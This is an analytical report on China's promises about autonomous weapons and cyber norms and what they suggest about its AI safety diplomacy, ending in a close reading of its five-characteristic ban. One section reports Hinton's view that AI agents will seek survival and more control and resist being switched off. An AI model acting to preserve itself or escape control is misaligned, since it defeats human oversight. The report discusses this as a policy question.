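# China's record on autonomous weapons and cyber norms as a guide to its AI safety diplomacy

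## The two UN processes and how to compare a promise with conduct

China takes part in international talks on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and says that AI should stay under human control. Most of its statements on the subject are only a few years old, but it has been making promises about autonomous weapons and hacking for longer. China says it supports a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, which are one kind of weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. It has also endorsed eleven UN norms of responsible state behaviour on hacking, and in 2015 its president, Xi Jinping, gave the American president, Barack Obama, a separate promise about the theft of trade secrets. Comparing these older promises with China's later conduct may help outsiders judge its newer promises on AI.

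*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, has already drawn on the cyber talks for lessons about future talks on military AI. Forecasting one government's behaviour is different from designing rules, though, and it starts with how each forum takes decisions and what kind of commitment results.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The convention contains only general provisions. The restrictions are in five protocols, each covering a type of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and states choose which protocols to accept. A binding agreement on autonomous weapons would most naturally be a sixth protocol.

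In a 2025 briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks, counted 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and stressed that they include all the major military powers. That is unusual, since the United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The trade-off for their participation is the consensus rule, which lets any party block a decision on procedure as well as substance. Varella (2024) recounts in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the others restricted the role of observers, so the annual meeting went ahead informally.

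Besides these annual meetings, the parties hold a review conference about every five years, where they can set up new bodies or redirect old ones. Informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The review conference of December 2016 then created a standing Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Despite its name, this weapons expert group consists of government delegations, and any party may attend.

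The group can do only what its mandate permits, so delegations fight over the wording. In December 2021, as GGE on LAWS (2022) records, the parties asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In November 2023 they gave it three years to work out "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus. They left open the type of instrument, which could be a protocol or a political declaration with no legal force. Delegations could therefore draft the contents of a treaty without having agreed to make one. In den Bosch told states that a legally binding instrument went beyond the mandate.

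The group produced a "rolling text", which the chair revised after each session. It contains a working description of the weapons, a part on international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war), prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and rules on who is responsible for an attack. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. China has proposed its own definition. The December version includes a proviso that nothing has reached consensus until everything has, so a delegation that does not object to a paragraph has not yet promised anything.

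Human control is the hardest term in the text. Almost every state accepts that people must exercise some judgement over the use of force, but states disagree about whether a person must approve each attack or may supervise a machine that attacks by itself. In den Bosch asked his audience whether an operator who takes a device out of its box before use has thereby intervened. He answered "Probably not", but where to draw the line and how to word it remained open. His own proposal, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", would make the required control depend largely on the context.

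A UN transcript records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Seventh Review Conference considered it in November. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The most detailed account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who campaigns for a treaty. The week began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been replaced by "elaborate", the verb used in 2021, and the reference to prohibitions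 and restrictions had been removed. Talks will continue until 2028, and the legal status of any result is undecided. The Swiss chair of the conference called this a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament, while Løvold called it a lowest common denominator.

### The cyber talks in New York

The UN's work on hacking between states has no underlying treaty and belongs to the General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit. UN documents discuss it under the heading "information and communications technologies", or ICTs. For years the Assembly gave the subject to small groups of governmental experts, whose members it chose for geographical balance and who reported by consensus. There have been six such groups since 2004, two of which ended without a report. Segal (2022), in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, told a commission of the US Congress that China sat on the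 first group and stayed in the process.

The fifteen members of the 2013 group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to cyberspace. Segal writes that American and Chinese officials then interpreted this agreement differently. The Americans argued that accepting the Charter also meant accepting the laws of armed conflict for cyber operations, while the Chinese emphasized the passages on state authority and non-interference.

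In 2015 a group of twenty governments set out the eleven voluntary norms that diplomats still cite, which this report calls the UN cyber norms. Later that year the General Assembly agreed by consensus that all states should be guided by the group's report, which gave the norms the endorsement of the whole UN membership.

The next group, enlarged to twenty-five members, broke up in 2017 without a report because it could not agree on whether a state under cyber attack may take countermeasures or invoke self-defence. Cuba publicly opposed allowing either. Segal notes that Russia and China shared Cuba's view and may have encouraged it behind the scenes, though he cannot show that they did. In any forum that works by consensus, delegations that dislike a text can stay silent while another delegation's objection blocks it. When a text passes, outsiders cannot tell who supported it and who merely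 accepted it. Recorded votes and a government's own written proposals are better evidence of what it wants. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, and it has taken up autonomous weapons alongside the Geneva talks.

After 2017 the cyber talks split in two. Russia proposed an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join, and the United States proposed another expert group. The Assembly approved both. Many diplomats feared two competing sets of norms, but the two chairs coordinated closely, and in 2021 both bodies adopted consensus reports that built on the 2015 norms. A second open-ended group ran from 2021 to July 2025 and ended with agreement on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The Mechanism held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026, and its two specialised groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December.

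EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes a new body that holds a plenary every year and a review conference in the fifth, then repeats the cycle. It still decides by consensus, so in practice every state has a veto. States have also carried over their old disagreement about whether the existing norms are enough. Some, notably the United States, think they are and want states to apply them, while others, including China and Russia, want a new treaty. Outside experts have had trouble getting in, because any state can keep an organisation out of the plenary by objecting, without giving a reason. States blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants.

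### Norm, pledge and treaty

These forums, and the summits beside them, produce commitments of three legal kinds.

Under international law, a treaty or protocol binds the states that join it. If a state breaks its obligations, the others may demand that it stop and make amends. However, a treaty can be binding without providing a way to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspectors.

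A voluntary norm is a shared rule of conduct that is not legally binding. The UN experts of 2015 described their norms as "voluntary, non-binding" and wrote that such norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise permits. A state that ignores one may damage its reputation, and other governments may cite the norm when they criticise or punish that state, but ignoring the norm does not in itself break the law. Some norms overlap with existing legal duties, so the same act can breach both a voluntary norm and binding law. The state then remains answerable under the law whatever it thinks of the norm.

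The third kind is a political pledge between leaders. In September 2015 Xi and Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. They signed no treaty, but Maurer (2016), in *The New Norms*, points to more practical pressure from American officials, who had signalled in the weeks before the summit that they were considering sanctions. A pledge like this can be quite specific, and it has a named counterpart who will notice a breach. It can also lose its force when either leader leaves office or relations worsen.

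A vague protocol may constrain a government less than a precise pledge backed by a threat, so ranking the three by how well states keep them would be a mistake.

### Four questions to put to every promise

Promises that differ this much in form are hard to compare directly. Four questions make it easier.

1. What do the words forbid? The pledge of 2015 covers theft for commercial advantage and leaves ordinary spying alone. American officials wanted that line. Segal quotes James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, who said of the theft of records from the government's personnel office that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". An operation of that sort, however damaging, falls outside the pledge.

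2. Whom does the promise bind? A protocol binds the states that accept it, and the pledge of 2015 concerned two governments. There is also the matter of who inside a state has to obey. Maurer warned in early 2016 that China was "not a monolithic hacking machine". Some hackers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, probably ran a profitable side business, he thought, and carrying out the pledge would test Xi's control over them. An order that subordinates ignore and an order that nobody gave look much the same to the victim.

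3. Could anyone see a breach? A drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may be the same drone with different software, and a foreign observer has little chance of telling them apart. Hacking leaves traces, but someone still has to establish who did it, which is the problem of attribution. The experts of 2015 wrote that the mere origin of an attack in a country's territory or networks may not be enough to blame its government, and that accusations "should be substantiated". Counts of detected intrusions have their own weakness: they go down when hackers stop, and they also go down when hackers learn to hide.

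4. What did the state then do? The evidence includes votes, draft texts, weapons programmes and intrusions, and the dates matter. If the behaviour had begun to change before the promise, the promise may not be the reason. It also matters what other governments did under the same commitment. A shortcoming that China shares with the United States and Russia is evidence about great powers and only weakly about China.

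### Three kinds of gap

At least three different things can be happening when words and conduct seem to diverge, though people tend to allege only bad faith. Renting a flat can illustrate all three.

The first is a narrow promise that its maker keeps. A landlord promises not to raise the rent this year, then raises it the following 1 January. He has done exactly what he said. The sensible response is to read his next promise closely and perhaps rely on what it literally says. If he had meanwhile told the neighbours that he protects his tenants from higher rents, the tenant could fairly complain about that claim, but not that he broke his promise.

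The case is simpler when someone breaks a clear promise. Suppose a tenant signs a lease that forbids dogs, then gets a dog a month later. Better wording would not have helped. Before signing anything else with this tenant, the landlord needs to know whether he would find out about another dog and what he could do about it.

In other cases, the two sides dispute what the promise means or what happened. The tenant agrees to leave the flat clean. On the last day, the landlord says that "clean" includes the inside of the oven and that the stain on the carpet is new. The tenant denies both. Photographs from the day he moved in would settle the argument about the stain, as verification can settle factual disputes between states, but not the argument about the oven, because he and the landlord never agreed on what "clean" covered.

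## Three readings of China's record

Observers of China's promises on weapons and hacking mostly work from the same documents but disagree about what kind of government wrote them. Some see the record as a warning. In their view, Beijing backs rules that require it to give up nothing, and uses the talks to gain standing and constrain its rivals. The Chinese government says it keeps the agreements it signs, and several outside scholars lend this some support by finding that China behaves much like other great powers. There is also a case for setting the record aside, because a state can benefit from spying and weapons but has nothing to gain from losing control of its own AI.

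### The record as a warning

On 13 April 2018, Chinese diplomats told the weapons expert group in Geneva that they wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese armed forces at an American think tank, opened *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) with this coincidence. The two announcements were compatible. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, the delegation had stressed that its proposed ban covered only use, so a state could accept it and still develop and build the weapons.

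Kania's reasoning begins with the PLA, which expects AI to transform warfare. An offer to give up autonomous weapons would run against its plans, and the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had all openly rejected a ban, so China's support for one needs an explanation.

Kania next compares what the diplomats said with what they wrote. In a December 2016 position paper, China supported a binding protocol modelled on the one against blinding lasers. In its April 2018 position paper, which appeared a few days before the delegation called for a ban, China left out that support and asked only for "full consideration" of general legal norms. It also defined the weapons by five characteristics that together exclude any machine with a working off switch. The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" far more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue,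 distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania suspects that the diplomats and the soldiers may be working from different ideas. The two definitions are only loosely comparable, since an AI weapon need not be fully autonomous.

She then turns to the PLA's doctrine of what it calls legal warfare, in which it tries to claim the stronger legal position and restrict an opponent through law, and is less interested in accepting restrictions itself. Kania concludes from all this that the vagueness may be deliberate. It would let China keep developing weapons while publicly siding with the campaign for a ban. That campaign would mainly put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces have to consider public opinion. She sees a precedent in cyberspace, where Chinese officials denounced American "hegemonism" and called for cooperation while the PLA built up its own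 offensive forces.

Kania is right to offer this only as a possibility, because a government can benefit from a policy it chose for other reasons.

Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum reaches a similar verdict in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (March 2026), but his argument relies much less on ambiguity. China had held to the same definition for years by the time he wrote, and Mako objects to the definition itself.

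He starts with the condition that China attaches to a treaty. In 2024 its diplomats said that they would support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and they repeated the point at the UN General Assembly in October 2025. They said states must first agree on what the weapons are and what the rules would cover. China answers both questions with the five characteristics, which Mako reads as cumulative, so the ban would apply only to a weapon that has all five. Everything else would need only "appropriate" human involvement. In practice, that standard fits a supervisor watching the machine better than a person approving each attack.

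Mako adds that the weapons outside the ban are themselves dangerous. A machine under human supervision could still fail to tell civilians from combatants in a crowded place, or misjudge how many bystanders an attack would harm. Commanders are responsible for such failures under international humanitarian law, but the more the machine decides, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible. Outsiders also cannot check the weapons, because China reveals very little about the legal reviews of new weapons that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires it to conduct. Mako concedes that other major powers are similarly secretive.

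China's condition for negotiating is that states first agree on a definition, but its own narrow definition is one reason they haven't. In a forum that needs consensus, China can support a treaty for years without having to decide whether to sign one. Mako calls this stance "comfortable" and expects no real change without outside pressure, which he does not foresee. The condition also has an innocent explanation, since any government has good reason to ask what a ban covers before negotiating it.

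Others have made parts of the same case. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes Beijing's support for a ban as on-and-off hedging that has not slowed the PLA. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from India's Takshashila Institution, emphasizes China's desire to look like a responsible international player.

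Kania and Mako imply different precautions. If Mako is right, China's promise was narrow but not broken, so reading the next one closely should be enough, but if Kania is right, the next one may have no settled meaning. A ban this narrow would hardly restrict American weapons either, so anyone who thinks China wants to constrain its rivals has to explain why it would propose such a ban. Kania would answer that the pressure comes from public opinion, not the text, but that pressure works only while the people applying it overlook the narrow definition.

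### The record of an ordinary great power

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, is the fullest official defence of China's record. It states that China has signed or ratified more than twenty multilateral arms control treaties and "strictly complies" with them.

On chemical weapons, they can offer evidence as well as assertion. The treaty banning these weapons gives international inspectors the right to visit sites in member states. The Chinese government says it had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial plants, and that no other member has received more. A country with a large chemical industry will attract many inspections, and the total does not show what the inspectors found. Still, China has allowed foreign inspectors into its factories for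 decades.

The government also says that it has kept a moratorium on nuclear tests since signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. If the claim is correct, China has kept a promise that restricts its own weapons development, even though the treaty has never entered into force.

The other half of the defence compares China with "a certain country", plainly the United States. The white paper complains that this country withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It did, but both treaties were between Washington and Moscow and neither limited Chinese missiles, so China never had to choose between staying and leaving.

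On hacking, the government says it is committed to "full observation and implementation" of the UN framework that contains the cyber norms. It describes China as a long-standing victim of foreign espionage and accuses an unnamed country of attacking other nations' critical infrastructure. On military AI, it says that China will not join an arms race and that "all relevant weapons systems" must remain under human control. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, used almost the same phrase at the United Nations on 8 October 2026, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). The word "relevant" makes it debatable which systems he meant.

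Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, interprets the white paper as a sign that Beijing wants to help design the rules for space, cyberspace and AI. Analysts elsewhere were less enthusiastic. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that the white paper might disappoint readers who wanted more detail about China's nuclear arsenal. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"* notes that the white paper was Beijing's first statement of nuclear policy since the arsenal's rapid growth became public.

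China's support for outside checks varies with the weapon. The government wants a binding protocol with effective verification for biological weapons, but it argues that transparency about its own nuclear forces should be voluntary and that openness about intentions matters most. It describes those forces as the minimum that national security requires. No treaty defines that minimum, so nobody can show that China has exceeded it.

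#### Learning or adapting

Scholars outside China were debating its arms control conduct long before AI became part of the discussion. Under Mao, China dismissed arms control as a way for the superpowers to preserve their advantage, but by the mid-1990s it had signed or joined most of the main treaties. In 1996 Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, framed the debate about this change as one between learning and adaptation. A government that adapts keeps its old aims but changes its tactics, signing because refusal has become embarrassing or damaging. One that learns comes to see its own security differently and would want the treaty even without outside scrutiny. Both would sign, so the difference becomes visible later, when the pressure stops or the treaty begins to restrict something the armed forces want.

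Kania herself cites Johnston's research, which found that China after Mao was willing, in some cases, to make "self-constraining commitments" on arms control. This counts against the view that Beijing accepts only rules that don't constrain it, although the finding covers only some cases.

China's record on missile exports in the same period is less flattering. Beijing took on more commitments against spreading weapons technology, but some Chinese missile assistance to Pakistan and Iran continued. American inducements and penalties were a major cause of the improvement that did occur. They also encouraged China to turn its pledges into domestic rules and to train its own arms control specialists, who then had a professional interest in seeing the rules work. Adaptation under pressure can therefore produce rules and expertise that outlast the pressure, but it takes time and a foreign government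 willing to keep pushing.

Johnston later moved away from overall verdicts. In *China in a World of Orders*, Johnston (2019) argues that there are several international orders, covering matters such as trade, the environment and military affairs, and that China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. On this view, its conduct under the chemical weapons treaty is limited evidence about its conduct in cyberspace. In *Norm diffusion in cyber governance*, Chen and Gao (2024) studied cyberspace directly, using official documents and interviews with Chinese officials and experts. They found that China promotes its own ideas mainly through existing forums, above all the UN, and has only modest ambitions to overturn the system. Their study concerns how China makes rules, though, and a country can respect the UN's procedures while its hackers ignore the resulting norms.

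#### The company China keeps

The most useful comparison on autonomous weapons is *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023), which examines China, Russia and the United States. All three were investing heavily in the technology, and each kept its freedom of action in a different way. American officials called human judgement "a flexible term" that depends on circumstances. Russian officials wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. China supported a ban but defined the weapons it would cover narrowly. The study concludes that the conduct of all three countries hurt the talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames the weak result of the latest review conference on big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

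In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that the Chinese and American positions are not fundamentally at odds in spirit, and he calls China's approach the more explicitly regulatory of the two. His own examples suggest that the American approach is more regulatory. He cites a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, while his Chinese examples are diplomatic initiatives and position papers. Bode and colleagues found no public Chinese law or measure against developing autonomous weapons, and little information on whether the PLA was preparing one. The American directive does not ban such weapons either, but it is public.

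Bode and her colleagues also suggest why China wants a ban. Chinese officials worry less about robots taking over than about a technologically stronger country using autonomous weapons to start wars or dominate others. A ban might restrain such a country. Chinese analysts had watched American forces defeat Iraq quickly in 1991 and then hunt suspected terrorists with drones after 2001. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a study of Chinese-language scholarship, likewise found that the United States is central to how Chinese strategists think about militarized AI.

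Critics and defenders can agree that China hopes to restrain the United States, but they differ on whether that counts against China. Governments often seek arms control to limit an opponent, and a selfish motive can make a commitment more dependable for as long as the motive lasts. China would have less reason to want a ban if the PLA came to believe it was ahead. Bode and her colleagues, who attended the Geneva talks, already saw the Chinese position becoming more ambivalent and noticed little urgency about a treaty.

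Chinese delegates do not accept that their definition is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes scholars who interviewed them and reported that they expected rapid progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in countries such as the United States. This would explain why the delegates insist on full autonomy, but not why the ban should cover only weapons that are also indiscriminate and impossible to stop, since an army has little use for such weapons.

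China's position may not follow a single plan. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) traces China's ambivalence to competing practices in the economy, science, defence and diplomacy. If that is right, Kania's word "strategic" overstates how coordinated Beijing is. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), which surveys official, military and academic writing, allows for both explanations. It finds that Chinese actors use ambiguity deliberately and also have a real debate about the ethics of military AI.

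The defence of China's record, even if entirely right, offers limited reassurance about its promises on AI. Brookings' *China and the challenge to global order* argues that treaties guide leading states but do not compel them. If so, it is unfair to single China out for treating its commitments loosely. But a government deciding whether to rely on a Chinese promise still has to judge whether China will keep it, and other great powers' failings do not make that more likely.

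### The record as a poor guide to AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work underlying modern AI, spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. *'Godfather of AI' warns governments to collaborate before it's too late*, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that he thought international cooperation was unlikely on cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons and fake videos. But he said no country wants AI to dominate humanity, so governments could build a network of institutions to work on AI "that doesn't want to get rid of people". Pandaily's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* quotes an interview in which he called this the "one core consensus" that could unite all nations.

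The argument depends on Geoffrey Hinton's view of how the danger arises. In *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, Jin and Qian (2025) report him saying that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. Hinton expects them to seek more control to do so, and he doubts that people could simply switch off a system much cleverer than themselves. This reasoning applies to developers of any nationality.

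Hinton was talking about states in general, not China in particular. Applied to China, his point is about who benefits and who is harmed. When a Chinese hacker steals an aircraft design, China benefits at someone else's expense. When the PLA fields a faster weapon, it hopes that its opponents will face most of the danger. A government that breaks a promise in either field gets something it wants, but an AI that escapes its makers' control is a problem for the makers first. China would have reason to prevent that even without a treaty or an inspector, so its behaviour in fields where it gains from cheating would be weak evidence of how it would act on AI control.

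Some of the best support comes from China's critics. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to deploy fully autonomous weapons, because its commanders prize central control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson list control led by the Communist Party among the defining principles of Chinese thinking on military AI. Control in this sense includes political obedience. Kania mentions a Chinese chatbot that went offline after answering "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. This attitude gives the government a strong motive to keep AI under control, but its idea of a well-controlled system may not reassure people in other countries.

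The argument also suggests another way to read China's proposed weapons ban, which would cover a machine that nobody can stop, that learns beyond its makers' expectations and that kills without distinction. An army would be unlikely to order such a weapon, but the description fits an AI that has escaped control fairly well. One commenter under the forum post complained that the ban would cover nothing anyone would try to build, short of a superintelligence. That is a serious defect in an arms control proposal, though it is more encouraging as a sign of what Beijing would sincerely like to prevent.

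There are strong objections. The most serious is that governments choose how quickly to build AI, how much to test it and when to deploy it, not whether to lose control of it. A country that cuts corners keeps the whole advantage but shares the risk with everyone else. Qi writes that the two militaries each fear falling behind, so they may "win the race but lose security", and that recognising a common risk is not enough by itself to stop this cycle. If the choice that matters is whether to slow down, governments face much the same temptation as in an arms race, and China's conduct on weapons becomes relevant again.

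Governments may also disagree about what the danger is. A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and radiation nobody disputes. With AI, one government may fear mass unemployment and another a machine takeover, and governments now compete over how to define the risk. Hinton's consensus depends on their having already settled this disagreement.

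His comparison with Soviet and American cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons is weaker than it sounds, because the two superpowers were mainly trying to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb while keeping their own arsenals. Limits on advanced AI would have to apply to the leading developers themselves.

The argument applies equally to evidence in China's favor, so anyone who uses it to set aside the hacking should also set aside the 701 chemical inspections. That would leave China's interest in not losing control, how well its leaders understand that interest, and whatever outsiders can observe of its AI developers.

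### Four points in dispute

The first disagreement is whether China's proposed weapons ban would prohibit anything in practice. Mako's case depends on the claim that the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. If China meant any one of them to be enough, most of his criticism would fail. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover development as well as use. Kania understood in 2018 that China wanted to ban only use, but Bode and her colleagues cite a 2021 Chinese statement supporting an agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons.

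The main test of whether pledges changed China's conduct is Xi's 2015 promise to Obama about commercial cyber theft. A fall in such theft would count against the view that Chinese promises are empty, but it would leave open Johnston's question of whether Beijing had learned or only adapted. If hackers stopped only while Beijing faced the threat of sanctions, it had adapted, but the case for learning would be stronger if the restraint lasted after relations soured.

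To show that Chinese hacking broke a norm, an accuser has to establish both that China was responsible and that the norms forbid what it did. Beijing denies responsibility and presents itself as a victim, and what the norms forbid is also disputed.

The last question is whether any of this applies to AI. Hinton's argument is about motives, and Mako's complaint could hold even if Hinton is right. A government that genuinely fears losing control of AI may still draft its promises so that they cover none of its own projects.

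## What China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would forbid

China has put its position on autonomous weapons in writing several times since 2016. As its description of the weapons it would ban became more exact, it covered fewer weapons.

### From 2016 to the five characteristics

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016), China backed a binding protocol on autonomous weapons before states had agreed on what it would cover. It offered no definition of these weapons and argued that states had to settle on one first. It also wanted a strict definition of the human operator's role and rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control", two common phrases in the debate, as too vague.

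At that time, China doubted that the weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and it stated that they could not make proportionate decisions, which weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. It also feared that they would make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent. It argued that legal reviews of new weapons could not solve these problems because each country conducts its own and the results are not binding. It therefore wanted a protocol on "issues related to the use of LAWS".

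On 13 April 2018, Chinese diplomats called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and campaigners asked them how far it would go. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, records that China supported a ban on using the weapons, "but not development or production". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) still added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week.

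China's April 2018 paper, as Kania quotes it, used the five characteristics to describe all lethal autonomous weapons, so a machine without them did not count as one. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeated the list almost word for word but applied it only to "unacceptable" weapons, which states should prohibit. States would regulate the remaining, "acceptable" weapons. This was a modest concession, because the discussion now included weapons outside the ban.

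The 2022 paper defines the five characteristics as follows.

1. **Lethality** means a payload, and the means to deliver it, sufficient to kill. An unarmed surveillance drone lacks this however independently it flies.
2. **Autonomy** means that no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task". Because of the word "entire", a single human approval along the way would take a weapon out of the ban.
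3. **Impossibility of termination** means that once the operation has started, nobody has any way to end it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing** means that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. **Evolution** means that the device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The fourth characteristic reverses part of China's 2016 argument. China then treated the inability to tell soldiers from civilians as a fault of autonomous weapons in general and a reason for a treaty on all of them. Under the later definition, the ban applies only to weapons that attack without regard to their target. It would no longer cover a machine that looks for lawful targets but often picks the wrong ones.

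### Whether a weapon needs all five

Most criticism of the Chinese proposal, including Mako's, assumes that the ban would cover only weapons with all five characteristics. But the 2022 paper says the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to the following". A hopeful reader might take this to mean that the list contains warning signs, any one of which could make a weapon unacceptable.

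The proposal cannot mean that any one characteristic on its list is enough to ban a weapon. If lethality were enough, the treaty would ban rifles. Autonomy cannot be enough either, because China writes that acceptable weapons may have a high degree of it.

China is plainer in the paper's next paragraph, which describes weapons "with all of the five characteristics" as clearly anti-human and suggests a legal instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems". This supports Mako. It also means that adding a sixth characteristic under the open-ended phrase would narrow the ban, because a weapon would have to meet one more condition.

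Chinese specialists have understood the list in much the same way. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary by a working group at the Tsinghua centre, says that unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" the five characteristics. The Chinese edition, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), says the same and lists two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, among the group's members. The group's paraphrase does not bind the government, but it is helpful because China (2022) marked the English version of its July paper as an unofficial translation, and an argument about "include" should not rest on a translator's choice of word.

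China's paper also defines acceptable weapons, but some weapons fit neither definition, a problem Mako does not address. Acceptable weapons are always under human control, can be suspended by people at any time, and comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law. A drone that nobody can call back, but that attacks only tanks and never learns, lacks two of the five characteristics, so the ban would not apply. It isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it, and the paper contains no third category. China again proposed to classify the weapons as either "acceptable" or "unacceptable" in a May 2024 reply to the Secretary-General, which the United Nations published.

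China proposed a treaty ban only on weapons with all five characteristics. The text leaves some room for a broader ban, since these weapons might only be the clearest cases of unacceptable ones. If every weapon that fails the test for acceptable is unacceptable, the ban would cover any autonomous weapon that people cannot stop, which is far more than China's critics think. China has had four years to say that it meant this, but Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, saw no change in its position through the 2025 sessions, and China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, contains no new definition.

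The cumulative reading therefore better describes the ban China has proposed. China has not explained how it would treat the weapons in between. To clarify this, any delegation in Geneva could ask whether China would accept a ban on weapons that cannot be suspended.

### One munition in three versions

Suppose an army has a small drone carrying a warhead. A crew launches it towards an area twenty kilometres across, where it circles for up to four hours, searching for the signal of one type of air-defence radar. When it detects that signal, it dives at the source and explodes without anyone approving the attack.

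Weapons of this general kind, known as loitering munitions, already exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, counts some of them as autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC also notes there that armed forces use autonomous weapons against radars.

**Version A has an abort link.** An operator watches a screen and can call off the dive. The warhead would kill the radar's crew, so the drone is lethal in China's sense. It has none of the other characteristics, because the operator can intervene and end the operation, and the drone attacks only one kind of target and does not learn. China would presumably call it acceptable, although no person chose the target or approved the strike. The glossary from Tsinghua's CISS is stricter than the government. It includes human confirmation before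 a strike in "meaningful human control", and version A would fail that test.

An abort link also works only while the signal gets through. Air defenders have good reason to jam it, and once they do, nobody can stop the version A drone. China's requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon "at any time" might rule out a link that can be jammed. But a state could argue that it designed the weapon to be stoppable and that the enemy caused the failure. The 2022 paper does not address this case.

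**Version B** has no link, so nobody can reach it after launch. It has lethality, autonomy and, on the most natural reading, impossibility of termination. A timer that makes it crash after four hours complicates the third, because the operation does end, though not when anyone chooses. Version B attacks only one type of radar, so it does not kill regardless of target, and it does not evolve. Because it has only three of the five characteristics, it is outside the ban.

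**Version C has no abort link and learns in the field.** When the enemy changes its radar signals, the drone updates its own model of what to attack. If it does this as its designers planned, it has not exceeded anyone's expectations, so it lacks the fifth characteristic, evolution. If it starts to identify the weather radar at a civilian airport as a target, it has probably evolved in China's sense, but it still attacks only radars. It would meet the fourth test, indiscriminate effect, only if its learning went so wrong that it attacked more or less anything. Even then, adding an abort link would take it out of the banned category.

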